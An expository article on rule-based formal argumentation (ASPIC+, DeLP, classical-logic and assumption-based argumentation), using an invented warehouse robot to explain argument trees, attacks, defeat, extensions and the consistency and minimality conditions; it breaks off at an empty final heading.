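# Arguments built as trees of rules and facts, and whether they explain an agent's decisions

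## How an argument is built from facts and rules

Formal argumentation is a field of artificial intelligence in which a program reaches conclusions by constructing arguments, finding conflicts among them and working out which arguments survive. It grew out of the study of everyday reasoning, where information is often incomplete or contradictory. Ordinary deduction is of little help there because it yields nothing useful from incomplete information and allows any conclusion at all from contradictory information. An argumentation system lets a program draw the conclusion that usually holds and withdraw it if a good reason against it appears.

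In the rule-based branch of the field, an argument is a tree. Its leaves are facts, the statements that the program starts from. Rules lead from the facts to intermediate conclusions, and from these to one final conclusion at the root. Each intermediate conclusion, together with everything beneath it, is itself an argument, called a subargument. The tree shows the grounds for its conclusion. How well it also explains what the program then does depends partly on which trees count as arguments (some systems admit only those that contain no contradictions and nothing superfluous) and partly on what people want from an explanation.

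In 1987 the American philosopher John Pollock published a system of this kind, which Prakken (2017), in *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation*, regards as arguably the first mature one. Guillermo Simari and Ron Loui followed in 1992 with a system that led to the language Defeasible Logic Programming (DeLP). In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung showed that a program can decide which arguments to accept using only the pattern of attacks among them. Prakken, Sanjay Modgil and others later combined Dung's method with an account of the internal structure of arguments to create ASPIC+, a widely used general framework named after a European research project that ran from 2004 to 2007.

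### The recursive definition

ASPIC+ is a framework for specifying argumentation systems. In *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken (2013) ask its user to supply a logical language with a negation sign, a set of facts and two sets of rules. Strict rules are written with a single arrow, φ₁, …, φₙ → ψ, and defeasible rules with a double one, φ₁, …, φₙ ⇒ ψ. Modgil and Prakken (2018) explain in *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* that anyone who accepts the conditions of a strict rule must accept its conclusion no matter what, while a defeasible rule binds only as long as there is no good reason against its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park and Holland Park is in London, then John must have been in London, so this rule is strict. If someone saw John in Holland Park, he was usually there, but the witness could be mistaken, so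 this rule is defeasible.

Facts also come in two sorts. Axioms are certain, and nobody can attack them. Ordinary premises are uncertain and open to attack.

An invented case shows how the parts fit together. A warehouse robot has to decide whether to drive into an aisle. It starts from four facts: the aisle is clear on the map, the parcel is urgent, the floor sensor reads damp, and the maintenance log lists the sensor as faulty. All four are ordinary premises, since maps go out of date and logs contain mistakes. The robot also has five defeasible rules:

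- d1: clear on the map ⇒ passable
- d2: passable, urgent ⇒ enter
- d3: damp reading ⇒ wet
- d4: wet ⇒ not passable
- d5: sensor faulty ⇒ not d3

The last rule relies on the names that ASPIC+ can give to defeasible rules. A rule's name is itself a statement in the language, meaning "this rule applies", so an argument can conclude "not d3", which denies that a damp reading is a reason here to think the floor is wet. Rules like these concern particular statements rather than general laws of logic, and *Grounding Rule-Based Argumentation Using Datalog* (2025) describes the style of ASPIC+ built from them as arguably the most widely used.

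An argument is then anything that the following three clauses produce in a finite number of steps.

1. Every fact φ is an argument. Its only premise is φ, its conclusion is φ, its only subargument is itself, and it has no last rule.
2. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments, and a strict rule leads from their conclusions to ψ, then A₁, …, Aₙ → ψ is an argument.
3. If A₁, …, Aₙ are arguments, and a defeasible rule leads from their conclusions to ψ, then A₁, …, Aₙ ⇒ ψ is an argument.

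An argument A that ends in a rule has ψ as its conclusion and that rule as its last rule (TopRule in the formal notation). It inherits its premises and most of its subarguments from the arguments it joins:

Prem(A) = Prem(A₁) ∪ … ∪ Prem(Aₙ)

Sub(A) = Sub(A₁) ∪ … ∪ Sub(Aₙ) ∪ {A}

The clause that counts a fact as an argument gives the recursion a starting point. It can look odd, because in ordinary speech a bare fact is not an argument for anything. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), which applies ASPIC+ to moral choices, calls it a trivial argument. *ABDA-NL* (2026), a system that lets users explore such reasoning in plain English, gets the same starting point by treating each fact as a strict rule with no conditions.

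The robot's argument for entering looks like this, with the root at the top:

```
                 enter
                   ⇑  d2
          ┌────────┴────────┐
       passable           urgent
          ⇑  d1
   clear on the map
```

It has four subarguments:

| Subargument | Form | Premises | Conclusion | Last rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | clear on the map | clear on the map | clear on the map | none |
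| A2 | A1 ⇒ passable | clear on the map | passable | d1 |
| A3 | urgent | urgent | urgent | none |
| A4 | A2, A3 ⇒ enter | clear on the map, urgent | enter | d2 |

A4 appears in its own list of subarguments because every argument is defined as a subargument of itself. The others, A1, A2 and A3, are its proper subarguments.

The same facts and rules yield five more arguments, for nine in all. B1 is the damp reading, B2 adds d3 to conclude that the floor is wet, and B3 adds d4 to conclude that the aisle is not passable. C1 is the entry in the maintenance log, and C2 adds d5 to conclude that d3 does not apply. The four facts do not contradict one another, since a map can show a clear aisle while a sensor reads damp. The conflict between A2 and B3 appears only once the robot applies its defeasible rules. Prakken points out that in systems where every step is deductive, arguments can conflict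 only if the starting information is inconsistent.

### Three places to attack

Attacks in ASPIC+ aim at the parts of an argument that could be wrong, and there are three.

An ordinary premise can be wrong. Suppose a dispatcher's message supported the conclusion that the parcel is not urgent. That argument would undermine A3, and therefore A4.

The conclusion of a defeasible rule can be wrong even when the rule's conditions hold. A2 ends in a defeasible rule and concludes "passable", so B3 rebuts it by concluding "not passable". A2 also rebuts B3, because B3 ends in a defeasible rule too.

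Finally, the application of a defeasible rule can fail. C2 undercuts B2 by giving the robot a reason not to infer "wet" from "damp reading", without giving it a reason to think the floor is dry. Pollock's standard example is an object that looks red. Learning that a red light shines on it removes the reason to call it red, though it may still be red. Writers who build arguments in classical logic often use "undercut" for an attack on a premise instead. Prakken traces this difference to a 1993 paper that adopted Pollock's term but not his meaning.

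In their tutorial, Modgil and Prakken reject a proposal to do without defeasible rules and put all the doubt into the premises. Under this proposal, the robot would reason strictly from "damp reading" and "the sensor works normally" to "wet", and the log entry would attack the second premise. They give two reasons for rejecting it. Some researchers have argued that such deductive reconstructions give counterintuitive results. People also jump to conclusions that usually hold and then argue over them, and Modgil and Prakken want the formalism to resemble this practice. Prakken quotes a blunter claim by Pollock, that "All interesting reasoning outside mathematics involves defeasible steps."

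In ASPIC+, an argument cannot attack a strict step, because the step cannot fail. Someone who disputes that John was in London must therefore dispute that he was in Holland Park or that Holland Park is in London. For the same reason, an argument cannot directly rebut the conclusion of a strict rule. *ABDA-NL* instead uses a variant called ASPIC-, which allows rebuttal of any subargument, whether its last rule is strict or defeasible. It cites an empirical study that found this closer to how people evaluate arguments. Modgil and Prakken restrict rebuttal for a formal reason. In a special case of ASPIC+, lifting the restriction lets the accepted conclusions contradict one another or leave out what strictly follows from them.

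All three definitions of attack refer to the subarguments of the target. Formally, A rebuts B *on* B′ if B′ is a member of Sub(B) that ends in a defeasible rule and A contradicts the conclusion of B′. B3 does not contradict "enter" itself, but it attacks A4 because it attacks A2, a subargument of A4. It would also attack any larger plan that relied on the aisle being passable. In the same way, C2 attacks B3 by attacking B2. An attack carries over to arguments built on its target, but not to the target's own subarguments. For example, a rule that forbids robots in that aisle during a stock count would be an objection to "enter" but would not affect the conclusion that the aisle is passable.

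An argument attacks another only through its own final conclusion. Suppose the robot extended B3 with a further rule, "not passable ⇒ take the next aisle". The longer argument would contain B3 but would not attack A2, because its conclusion, "take the next aisle", does not contradict "passable". Modgil and Prakken defend this restriction on the grounds that a critic in a debate puts forward only the part that contradicts the claim, without adding a further inference. Without this restriction, every extension of B3 would also attack A2, and in a rich enough logic there would be infinitely many such attackers.

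### When an attack succeeds

An attack establishes a conflict between two arguments, but whether it succeeds, and so becomes a defeat, may also depend on their relative strength. A rebuttal or an undermining attack fails if its target is strictly stronger than the attacker, while an undercut always succeeds. Modgil and Prakken argue that an undercut already amounts to a preference for not drawing the inference, so a ranking that overrode it would contradict that preference.

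An attacking argument has to be compared with the subargument it directly conflicts with. If we set the fault report aside, the robot might rank A2 below B3 but A4 above B3, because it highly trusts the rule about urgent parcels. If B3 were compared with A4 as a whole, its attack on A4 would fail while its attack on A2 succeeded. The robot would then accept both "enter" and "not passable", even though it had rejected A2, the subargument on which entering depends. ASPIC+ avoids this by comparing B3 with A2 in both cases, so B3 defeats both A2 and A4.

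ASPIC+ leaves the ranking of arguments to the user, but the tutorial describes two standard ways to derive one from a ranking of rules and premises. The last-link principle compares only the last defeasible rules of two arguments. The weakest-link principle compares all their uncertain parts and ranks the argument with the weakest part lower. The choice of principle can change what the robot does. Suppose d3 is the least reliable rule, d1 is better and d4 is the best, and the damp reading is less reliable than the map. Under the last-link principle, B3 beats A2 because B3 ends in d4 and A2 ends in d1, so the robot stays out. Under the weakest-link principle, B3 loses because its first step is unreliable, so the robot goes in.

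Modgil and Prakken use two examples to show that neither last link nor weakest link is right everywhere. In the first, a library dispute, snoring counts as misbehaviour and readers who misbehave lose access, but professors keep it. Some favour last link here, because the conflict is between the two rules on access. In the second, the rules are generalisations. People born in Scotland are usually Scottish and Scots usually like whisky, but fitness lovers usually do not. Here weakest link seems more intuitive, because doubt about an early step ought to carry through to the conclusion. The robot's rules about floors and maps resemble these generalisations.

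### Which arguments the robot accepts

Once the defeats are known, the inner structure of the arguments is no longer needed. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) treats arguments as points and attacks as arrows between them. Its "attack" corresponds to what ASPIC+ calls defeat. A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set S if S attacks every attacker of that argument. A conflict-free set is admissible if each of its members is acceptable with respect to it.

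An extension is a set of jointly acceptable arguments, and there are several kinds. A complete extension is an admissible set that contains every argument acceptable with respect to it. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains, and there may be more than one. The grounded extension is the smallest complete extension. It is unique, and a program can compute it by starting with the empty set, collecting every argument acceptable with respect to the current set, and repeating with the result until nothing changes.

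In the robot example, we assume for now that no argument is stronger than any other, so every attack succeeds. The five attacks are B3 on A2 and A4, A2 on B3, and C2 on B2 and B3. The first round adds the arguments that have no attackers, which are A1, A3, B1, C1 and C2. The second round adds A2 and A4, because C2 attacks their only attacker, B3. B2 and B3 stay out because C2 attacks them and nothing attacks C2. The third round adds nothing, so the grounded extension is {A1, A2, A3, A4, B1, C1, C2}, which contains the argument for entering.

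B1 is also in the set, so the robot still accepts that the sensor reads damp. It has only lost its reason for thinking the floor is wet, and it holds no view on whether the floor is dry. The result does not depend on how the arguments are ranked. C2's undercut removes B3 whatever the preferences are, so there is no need to settle whether A2 or B3 is stronger.

Without the log entry, A2 and B3 attack each other and no third argument breaks the tie, so with equal strengths the grounded extension shrinks to A1, A3, B1 and B2. The robot accepts neither "passable" nor "not passable", and it no longer accepts "enter". There are two preferred extensions, one containing A2 and A4 and the other containing B3. A credulous reasoner, which accepts whatever belongs to at least one of them, could still enter, but a sceptical reasoner, which accepts only what belongs to both, could not.

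Dung's examples follow these two patterns. In one, representatives of two governments blame each other for blocked negotiations. Then one adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, and this argument defends the first accusation just as the log entry defends A2. In the other example, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, the opposing argument is that as a Republican he is not, and the grounded extension is empty.

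### Two kinds of tree

The literature uses the word "tree" for two different things, and an account of explanation that confuses them goes wrong quickly. The tree inside an argument has statements at its nodes, and its branches are applications of rules. A4 is such a tree, with four statements. (Strictly, the structure is a tree only if the argument uses no premise twice, as Prakken notes; otherwise it is a graph, or a tree with a repeated leaf.)

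A dialectical tree has whole arguments at its nodes, and its branches are attacks. *A Logic Programming Framework for Possibilistic Argumentation with Vague Knowledge* (2012), which extends DeLP to uncertain and vague information, places the argument under examination at the root, its defeaters below it, their defeaters below them, and so on until the objections run out. Carried over to the robot, the method gives a tree with a single line:

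```
A4  enter
 └── B3  not passable         (attacks A4 at A2)
      └── C2  d3 does not apply   (attacks B3 at B2)
```

Evaluation starts at the bottom of the tree. C2 has no defeater, so it stands, which means B3 is defeated and A4 stands. A2 also attacks B3, but it does not appear as a reply because it is part of A4, and a line in such a tree cannot include a subargument of an earlier argument in that line. Without this condition, A2 and B3 could alternate as replies forever.

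Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter, who construct arguments in classical logic, call a tree of arguments and objections an "argument tree", which a newcomer would take to mean the tree inside an argument. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari contrast their dialectical tree with Prakken and Giovanni Sartor's dialogue tree, in which each branch is an exchange between a proponent and an opponent.

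The robot example shows why the distinction matters. The tree inside A4 is the same with or without the log entry. It concludes that the way is passable because it is clear on the map, and that the robot should enter because the way is passable and the task is urgent. The robot accepts A4 when the log entry is present, but not when the entry is missing and the strengths are equal. This difference appears only in the dialectical tree, so the tree inside A4 cannot explain it.

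### Arguments for beliefs and arguments for actions

Entering is something the robot does, so it is strange to call it true or false, but the rules so far have treated "enter" as a conclusion of the same kind as "passable". Amgoud (2012), in *A unified setting for inference and decision*, therefore separates epistemic arguments, which support beliefs, from arguments that support decisions.

Arguments for decisions come in two forms. A recommending argument reaches an action through a rule that ends in that action. A4 is an example, since d2 ends in "enter". A decision argument starts from a goal. If the robot's goal is for the parcel to arrive on time, and entering a passable aisle usually achieves this, the rule "passable, enter ⇒ on time" supplies an argument for entering. The rule ends in the goal, but the argument's conclusion is the action. An argument against entering has the same form,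 but its rule ends in an outcome the robot aims to avoid, as in "wet, enter ⇒ skid". Arguments for and against an action need not conflict, because the action can have both good and bad consequences.

Whichever form the argument takes, all its proper subarguments are epistemic. A1, A2 and A3 support beliefs, and only the last step of A4 reaches an action. Amgoud also forbids using a goal to justify a belief, so the robot cannot conclude from its goal of delivering the parcel that the aisle is passable. Epistemic arguments always rank above arguments for decisions, which can never defeat them. The robot has to settle whether the floor is wet before the danger of skidding can count against entering. Here the log entry rules out "wet", so the argument from skidding fails too.

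Amgoud's system also treats beliefs and decisions differently in the final step. It infers a belief, and treats it as true, if every extension contains an argument for it. It only ranks decisions, by the strength of the accepted arguments in their favour. That strength depends on the certainty of the beliefs used and the importance of the goal, and one simple way to combine the two is to take the lower value. On a scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 beats one with certainty 1 and importance 5. Amgoud concedes that this rule is open to discussion, because it gives certainty and importance equal weight. Someone might prefer a certain argument with small consequences (certainty 5, importance 1) to a rather implausible one for a very important goal (certainty 2, importance 5), although the rule ranks the second higher. For the robot, accepting A2 therefore means believing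 that the aisle is passable, while accepting A4 means having an undefeated reason to enter, which it would still have to weigh against the undefeated reasons for other actions.

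## The view that an argument must be consistent and minimal by definition

The three clauses of ASPIC+ accept every tree that the facts and rules can produce. A tree is still an argument even if one branch leads to "passable" and another to "not passable", and the system deals with its faults later. Other systems do not count such a tree as an argument. They require an argument to be consistent, so that its parts do not yield a contradiction, and minimal, so that the conclusion would no longer follow if any part were missing.

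In defeasible reasoning, these conditions go back to *A mathematical treatment of defeasible reasoning and its implementation* (Simari and Loui, 1992). Their system combined Pollock's theory of warrant, which determines which conclusions survive objections, with David Poole's idea that the more specific of two conflicting arguments should be preferred. García and Simari later adapted the system's definition of an argument for DeLP. Besnard and Hunter (2008), in *Logical Argumentation*, impose the same two conditions on arguments in classical logic and give a reason for each, so their version is the easiest place to start.

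### Premises and a claim

Besnard and Hunter begin with a finite store of statements, which may come from people who disagree. The store as a whole may therefore be contradictory, and so may a single statement in it. An argument is a pair ⟨Φ, α⟩. Φ, the support, is a set of statements from the store, and α is the claim. The pair must meet three conditions:

1. Φ is consistent.
2. Φ entails α in classical logic.
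3. No proper subset of Φ entails α.

The pair of support and claim leaves out the steps between them. Besnard and Hunter see no need to record these steps, because the inference is always classical entailment.

Suppose the store contains a, "a implies b" and c. The first two statements entail b, and so do all three together. The set of all three is not an argument, because b still follows without c.

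Now add not-a to the store. More sets entail b, because classical logic allows any conclusion from a contradiction. If a is true, then "a or b" is true as well. Given not-a, the true half must be b. Six sets now entail b, and only one of them is an argument:

| Support | Consistent | Minimal | Argument for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, a implies b | yes | yes | yes |
| a, a implies b, c | yes | no | no |
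| a, not-a | no | yes | no |
| a, not-a, c | no | no | no |
| a, a implies b, not-a | no | no | no |
| all four statements | no | no | no |

If minimality were the only condition, a and not-a together would count as a support for b, since neither statement entails b without the other. But the two statements have nothing to do with b and entail not-b equally well, so the consistency condition excludes them as a support. Both statements stay in the store. The statement a still belongs to the good argument for b, and not-a forms its own argument, which attacks that one. The system can then examine the conflict between the two arguments.

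Contradictions are not always so easy to see. Besnard and Hunter describe a dispute in which René Quiniou contends that John Slaney was in St-Malo on a certain day and Sophie Robin denies it. Three statements describe the situation:

- If Slaney was in St-Malo, Quiniou is right.
- It is not the case that if Robin is right, so is Quiniou.
- It is not the case that if Slaney was in St-Malo, Robin is right.

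All three sound reasonable, but in classical logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its consequent is false. The second statement therefore implies that Robin is right, and the third implies that she is wrong. Together they entail any claim, including "I am the Pope", and both are needed to entail it. Without the consistency condition, the dispute over St-Malo would therefore include a formally correct argument for that claim.

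Besnard and Hunter argue for minimality with a simpler example. Someone is retiring, must quit their job if they are retiring, and likes paprika. The first two statements make a good argument that this person must quit. The conclusion still follows if the third is added, but Besnard and Hunter find the resulting argument counterintuitive. They want an argument to make explicit the connection between a claim and the reasons for it, which it cannot do if the reasons include statements that the proof never uses. They hold minimality less firmly than consistency, calling it "not an absolute requirement", although some of their formal results depend on it.

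Their definition of attack gives another reason to require minimality, because a counterargument works by contradicting any part of the support, even a superfluous premise. If the support included the person's fondness for paprika, evidence that they dislike paprika would count as an objection to the claim that they must quit, even though it makes no difference to that claim.

The consistency and minimality conditions are closely related. Besnard and Hunter prove that ⟨Φ, α⟩ is an argument exactly when Φ together with the denial of α is a minimal inconsistent set, meaning a contradictory set that becomes consistent if any member is removed. The set {a, a implies b, not-b} is minimal in this sense. If we add the premise c, the set is no longer minimal, because it stays contradictory when c is removed. The set {a, not-a, not-b} isn't minimal either, because a and not-a contradict each other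 without not-b, the denial of the claim. So a contradictory support fails for much the same reason as a support with an unneeded premise, which is that some member of the set plays no part in the contradiction.

Minimality applies to whole statements. If the store contains "a and b" as a single statement, that statement is a minimal support for a, even though b is not needed. Besnard and Hunter's definition also requires every premise that the proof needs, including those too obvious to mention, so a minimal argument is not always brief. For example, people argue that Chemnitz cannot host the Summer Olympics because it is a small city and only a major city can host them. Besnard and Hunter point out that this does not follow in classical logic until someone adds that a small city is not a major one.

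### Sets of defeasible rules

DeLP applies the conditions to something else. A program in DeLP has a certain part, Π, which contains the facts and the strict rules, and a separate set of defeasible rules. In *Defeasible Logic Programming*, García and Simari assume that Π is free of contradictions. They then define an argument for a conclusion h as a set A of defeasible rules such that:

1. h follows by chaining rules from Π ∪ A.
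2. No statement follows from Π ∪ A together with its own negation.
3. No proper subset of A meets the first two conditions.

The robot's argument for entering can take this form with one change. Its four facts were open to attack in ASPIC+, whereas nothing can attack a fact in DeLP. García, Prakken and Simari (2019), in *A Comparative Study of Some Central Notions of ASPIC+ and DeLP*, express an uncertain premise as a defeasible rule with no conditions. To keep the example short, we can treat the four facts as certain. Π then contains "clear on the map", "urgent", the damp reading and the log entry, and the argument is

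⟨{d1, d2}, enter⟩

The set {d1, d2} meets the first condition because d1 leads from "clear on the map" to "passable", and d2 leads from "passable" and "urgent" to "enter". It meets the second because no two conclusions derivable from Π, d1 and d2 contradict each other. It is minimal because d1 alone derives only "passable", and d2 cannot be applied without d1. The set {d1, d2, d3} also derives "enter", but it is not minimal, and so not an argument, because d3 only adds that the floor is wet.

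DeLP has no direct counterpart to the rule d5, because a counterargument always contradicts a statement that its target derives. A programmer could write "damp reading, sensor faulty ⇒ not wet" instead, but this would turn the undercut into a rebuttal.

Facts and strict rules lie outside the set that must be minimal. The damp reading and the log entry are irrelevant to the argument for entering, but they do not make it fail the test, and neither would any number of other irrelevant facts in Π. If Π contains a, c and the strict rule a → b, the DeLP argument for b is the empty set, because b needs no defeasible rule. García and Simari show that this empty argument is the only one for any conclusion that follows strictly. If the defeasible rule a ⇒ b replaces the strict one, the argument is {a ⇒ b}. The fact a appears in neither argument.

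A DeLP argument therefore contains less information than the tree from the previous section. The set {d1, d2} lists the uncertain steps but not their order or the facts they start from. Anyone who wants to know which facts the robot relied on has to go back to the tree, which *Pruning Search Space in Defeasible Argumentation* (Chesñevar, Simari and García, 2000) calls a defeasible derivation tree.

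### Why DeLP bars contradictions

The argument about the Pope does not carry over to DeLP. A program that only chains rules can reach a statement only if that statement is a fact or the conclusion of some rule, so a contradiction does not let it derive whatever it likes. García and Simari have a different worry. Suppose the robot had two more rules:

- d6: passable ⇒ busy
- d7: busy ⇒ not passable

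Other robots tend to use a passable aisle, and a busy aisle is usually blocked. The set {d1, d6, d7} derives "not passable" from the map, and it needs all three rules to do so. But the derivation first concludes "passable" and depends on it. If the robot accepted "not passable", it would have to give up that earlier step.

Other approaches have to handle such arguments, which they call self-defeating, during evaluation. Such an argument would be an objection to itself, then an objection to that objection, and so on without end. García and Simari prove that no DeLP argument can defeat itself. If one did, its conclusion would conflict with something derived along the way, so Π ∪ A would be contradictory and A would not be an argument.

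The test covers everything in Π, including facts and rules that the argument never uses. Suppose the robot learns for certain that a barrier is down, and Π contains the strict rule "barrier down → not passable". Then {d1, d2} is no longer an argument for entering, although neither d1 nor d2 mentions a barrier. Besnard and Hunter check only the support, because their store as a whole may be contradictory.

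New information can therefore remove a DeLP argument as well as create one, and García and Simari contrast this with approaches in which new information only adds arguments. It can also make an argument smaller. If the robot learns for certain that the aisle is passable, {d2} is enough to derive "enter", so {d1, d2} is no longer minimal.

### The conditions inside an argument

In DeLP, ⟨B, q⟩ is a subargument of ⟨A, h⟩ if both are arguments and every rule in B is also in A. A subargument must therefore be consistent and minimal too. Every intermediate conclusion of an argument has at least one subargument, because the rules that derive it contain a minimal set that does so. This set is also consistent, because removing rules from a consistent set never adds conclusions.

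The robot's set {d1, d2} has four subsets:

| Subset | Argument for |
|---|---|
| {d1, d2} | enter |
| {d1} | passable |
| {d2} | nothing, because d2 needs "passable" |
| empty set | each of the four facts |

The argument for entering has slightly more subarguments in DeLP than in ASPIC+. The damp reading and the log entry count as subarguments even though they are not in its tree, because the empty set is a subset of every set. These additions are harmless because nothing in DeLP can attack a fact.

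García and Simari note that two arguments may not form an argument when put together. The combination may be inconsistent, or it may not be minimal. Suppose the robot had a rule "passable, wet ⇒ drive slowly". As long as d4 ("wet ⇒ not passable") is defeasible, the robot can combine d1, d3 and the new rule into an argument for driving slowly, because d4 is not part of the set. If d4 were strict, it would belong to Π, and the combination would derive both "passable" and "not passable". The robot would still have separate arguments for "passable" and for "wet", but it could not use them together. Whether a single rule is strict or defeasible can therefore decide whether an argument exists.

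An example from García and Simari's paper shows how a combination can fail to be minimal. Tina is a scared chicken. All chickens are birds, and birds usually fly. Chickens usually don't fly, but scared chickens usually do. We can argue that Tina flies because she is a bird, or because she is a scared chicken. Combining the rules from these two arguments does not make a third argument, because either rule alone would be enough.

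Besnard and Hunter's pairs have no intermediate conclusions and so no subarguments of this kind. Besnard and Hunter instead compare whole arguments, and call one more conservative than another if its support is part of the other's support and its claim follows from the other's claim. For example, someone who owns a private jet can afford a house in Queens Gardens, and someone who can afford a house there is rich. The argument that the owner can afford the house is more conservative than the argument that the owner is rich and can afford the house. It is not more conservative than the argument that the owner is rich, because being rich does not entail being able to afford that house. Being able to afford the house is still an intermediate step in that last argument, but the pair does not show it.

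### What the conditions are worth

Requiring minimality reduces the number of arguments. Given a, "a implies b" and ten irrelevant statements that contradict nothing, 1,024 different sets entail b, one for each selection of irrelevant statements, but only one of these sets is minimal. The reduction is large for a system that selects sets of statements from a store. It matters less for a system that builds trees, because a tree includes only leaves that some rule uses, so c would never have entered the argument for b.

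Minimality also keeps unnecessary rules from distorting the comparison between arguments. García and Simari follow Simari and Loui in using specificity to decide between rivals. One argument is more specific than another if any information that is enough to activate it also activates the other, but not the reverse. The argument that Tina flies because she is a scared chicken is more specific than the argument that she does not fly because she is a chicken, so Tina flies. If the first argument also contained the rule about birds, knowing only that Tina is a bird would be enough to activate it, while activating the second would still require knowing that she is a chicken. The padded argument would then be less specific by García and Simari's definition and would lose. The answer about Tina would stay the same, because the shorter argument would still win, but the system would have to build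 the padded argument and reject it.

Requiring minimality also helps people who read an argument. In *An approach to Decision Making based on Dynamic Argumentation Systems*, Ferretti, Tamargo and colleagues (2016) study a cleaning robot that has to choose which of three boxes to carry next. They argue that a choice backed by arguments is more open to discussion and criticism than one backed by a utility formula. When the argument is also minimal, every rule in it is needed, so a critic can refute the argument by refuting any one rule, and a defender can explain what would be lost without each rule.

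A minimal argument needs every one of its rules, but its conclusion may be reachable without some of them. In an example by Chesñevar and colleagues, an agent controls an engine with three switches, all of them on. One argument that the engine works has five rules: the first switch usually means that fuel is being pumped, pumped fuel usually means that the fuel supply is fine, two similar rules lead from the second switch to the oil supply, and an engine with fuel and oil usually works. Another argument has four rules, because it replaces the first two with a rule that leads directly from the third switch to the fuel supply. Both arguments are minimal, because neither set of rules contains the other. If the rule about pumped fuel is refuted, only the longer argument fails. Someone who saw only that argument could wrongly think that the agent's conclusion about the fuel supply depended on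 the pump.

Prakken, who helped create ASPIC+, agrees with García and Simari in their joint comparison that DeLP's definitions of argument and attack are intuitively appealing. The three warn, however, that the accepted conclusions may violate two standard requirements of consistency and closure. The definitions also take a lot of computation to apply. According to Chesñevar and colleagues, a DeLP program needs consistency checks both when it builds an argument and when it builds the tree of objections to it, and an exhaustive search becomes impractical for real-world problems.

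## The view that conflicts should be settled after arguments are built

Checking every argument for contradictions and unused parts takes a lot of computation, and some researchers think it is also unnecessary. They count any correct derivation as an argument. If a derivation is bad, they say, other arguments will attack it, and evaluating the attacks will remove it.

Suppose the warehouse robot's programmer adds a rule for conflicting evidence:

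- d8: passable, not passable ⇒ report a map error

The robot can now join A2, which concludes that the aisle is passable, to B3, which concludes that it is not. The result is an argument D for reporting a map error. DeLP would not count D as an argument, because D's rules derive a contradiction. ASPIC+ does count it, but D can never belong to an extension. A2 attacks D because D contains B3, and B3 attacks D because D contains A2. A set of arguments containing D would need B3 to defend D against A2, because only B3 attacks A2. But B3 also attacks D, so the set would contain a conflict. The attacks between A2 and B3 therefore exclude D without a separate consistency test.

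### A framework that covers faulty systems

ASPIC+ also leaves out the two conditions because its creators want to use it to study systems that behave badly as well as those that behave well. Prakken and Modgil (2012), in *Clarifying some misconceptions on the ASPIC+ framework*, defend this choice against criticism from Leila Amgoud. One of her examples has no rules and three premises: x, "x implies y" and not-y. Each premise is an argument by itself. None negates another, so there are no attacks, and the only extension contains all three. ASPIC+ classes the premises as consistent, although in classical logic they cannot all be true together.

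Prakken and Modgil reply that a formal language does not come with a fixed logic. People can interpret the same symbols classically or in many other ways, and these interpretations differ over what counts as a contradiction. In ASPIC+, consistency therefore depends on the strict rules the user supplies, and this example has none. If the user adds every classically valid inference as a strict rule, any two of the premises yield an argument against the third. This gives three preferred extensions, each keeping two of the premises, while the grounded extension keeps none.

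Prakken and Modgil also argue that a badly behaved system built in ASPIC+ is no objection to the framework, because the framework is meant for finding out which systems behave well. This defends the framework but doesn't help someone whose own system is faulty. In their tutorial, they let users choose their language, premises and rules, but warn that users must choose carefully to keep the accepted conclusions consistent. They give conditions on the rules, the axioms and the ranking of arguments that together guarantee consistency.

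Researchers can also use these conditions to examine existing systems by translating them into ASPIC+. Prakken and Modgil give several examples, including Carneades, which passes all the standard tests of consistency and closure, and assumption-based argumentation, which in general does not. If ASPIC+ had excluded contradictory arguments from the start, it could not have represented a system that allows them.

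Users who want the conditions can still add them. To cover argumentation in classical logic, Modgil and Prakken define a variant of ASPIC+ in which the premises of each argument must be consistent. This requirement rules out only contradictions that follow from the premises by strict rules. The contradiction in D comes from defeasible rules, so D would meet the requirement.

Modgil and Prakken also point out that ASPIC+ already has something like minimality, because an argument contains only premises that it uses. *Two forms of minimality in aspic+* (2017) describes a stronger requirement and finds it fully compatible with the framework. Anyone who wants this requirement can add it to the definition of an argument. In *Abstract Rule-Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Prakken welcome such variants because they let researchers compare the effects of design choices within one approach.

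### Deductions from assumptions

Assumption-based argumentation (ABA), which Bondarenko, Dung, Kowalski and Toni set out in a 1997 article, has only strict rules. All the uncertainty lies in the assumptions, statements that a reasoner accepts unless there is a reason not to. Each assumption has a contrary, a statement that counts against it. An argument is a deduction from assumptions, and if it concludes the contrary of an assumption, it attacks every argument that uses that assumption. These attacks always succeed, because ABA does not rank arguments by strength.

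The definition allows an argument to attack itself. Suppose the robot's floor sensor can test itself and display a fault code:

```
assumption:  sensor reliable   (contrary: sensor faulty)
fact:        fault code
rule:        sensor reliable, fault code → sensor faulty
```

The three arguments are E1, the assumption that the sensor is reliable; E2, the fault code; and E3, which uses the rule to conclude that the sensor is faulty. E3 relies on E1, but its conclusion counts against E1, so E3 attacks both E1 and itself.

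No conflict-free set can contain E3, because E3 attacks itself. The robot cannot accept E1 either, because E3 attacks E1 and no other argument attacks E3. The grounded extension therefore contains only E2. The robot accepts that the sensor has displayed a fault code, but takes no view on whether the sensor is reliable.

DeLP reaches the same result in a different way. We can write the assumption as a defeasible rule with no conditions, and "faulty" as "not reliable". Together with the fact and the strict rule, the assumption then leads to a contradiction, so DeLP has no argument for either "reliable" or "not reliable". ABA also rejects the corresponding arguments, but only after building them, which can be an advantage. If an engineer asks why the robot has stopped trusting its sensor, E3 gives the reason, whereas DeLP has no argument on the matter.

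But E3 blocks E1 even though the robot can never accept E3. That seems right here, because the fault code is a good reason to doubt the sensor. Blocking an argument unrelated to the sensor would be harmful. Modgil and Prakken show that this can happen in systems that combine defeasible rules with all of classical logic.

### Counting every valid derivation

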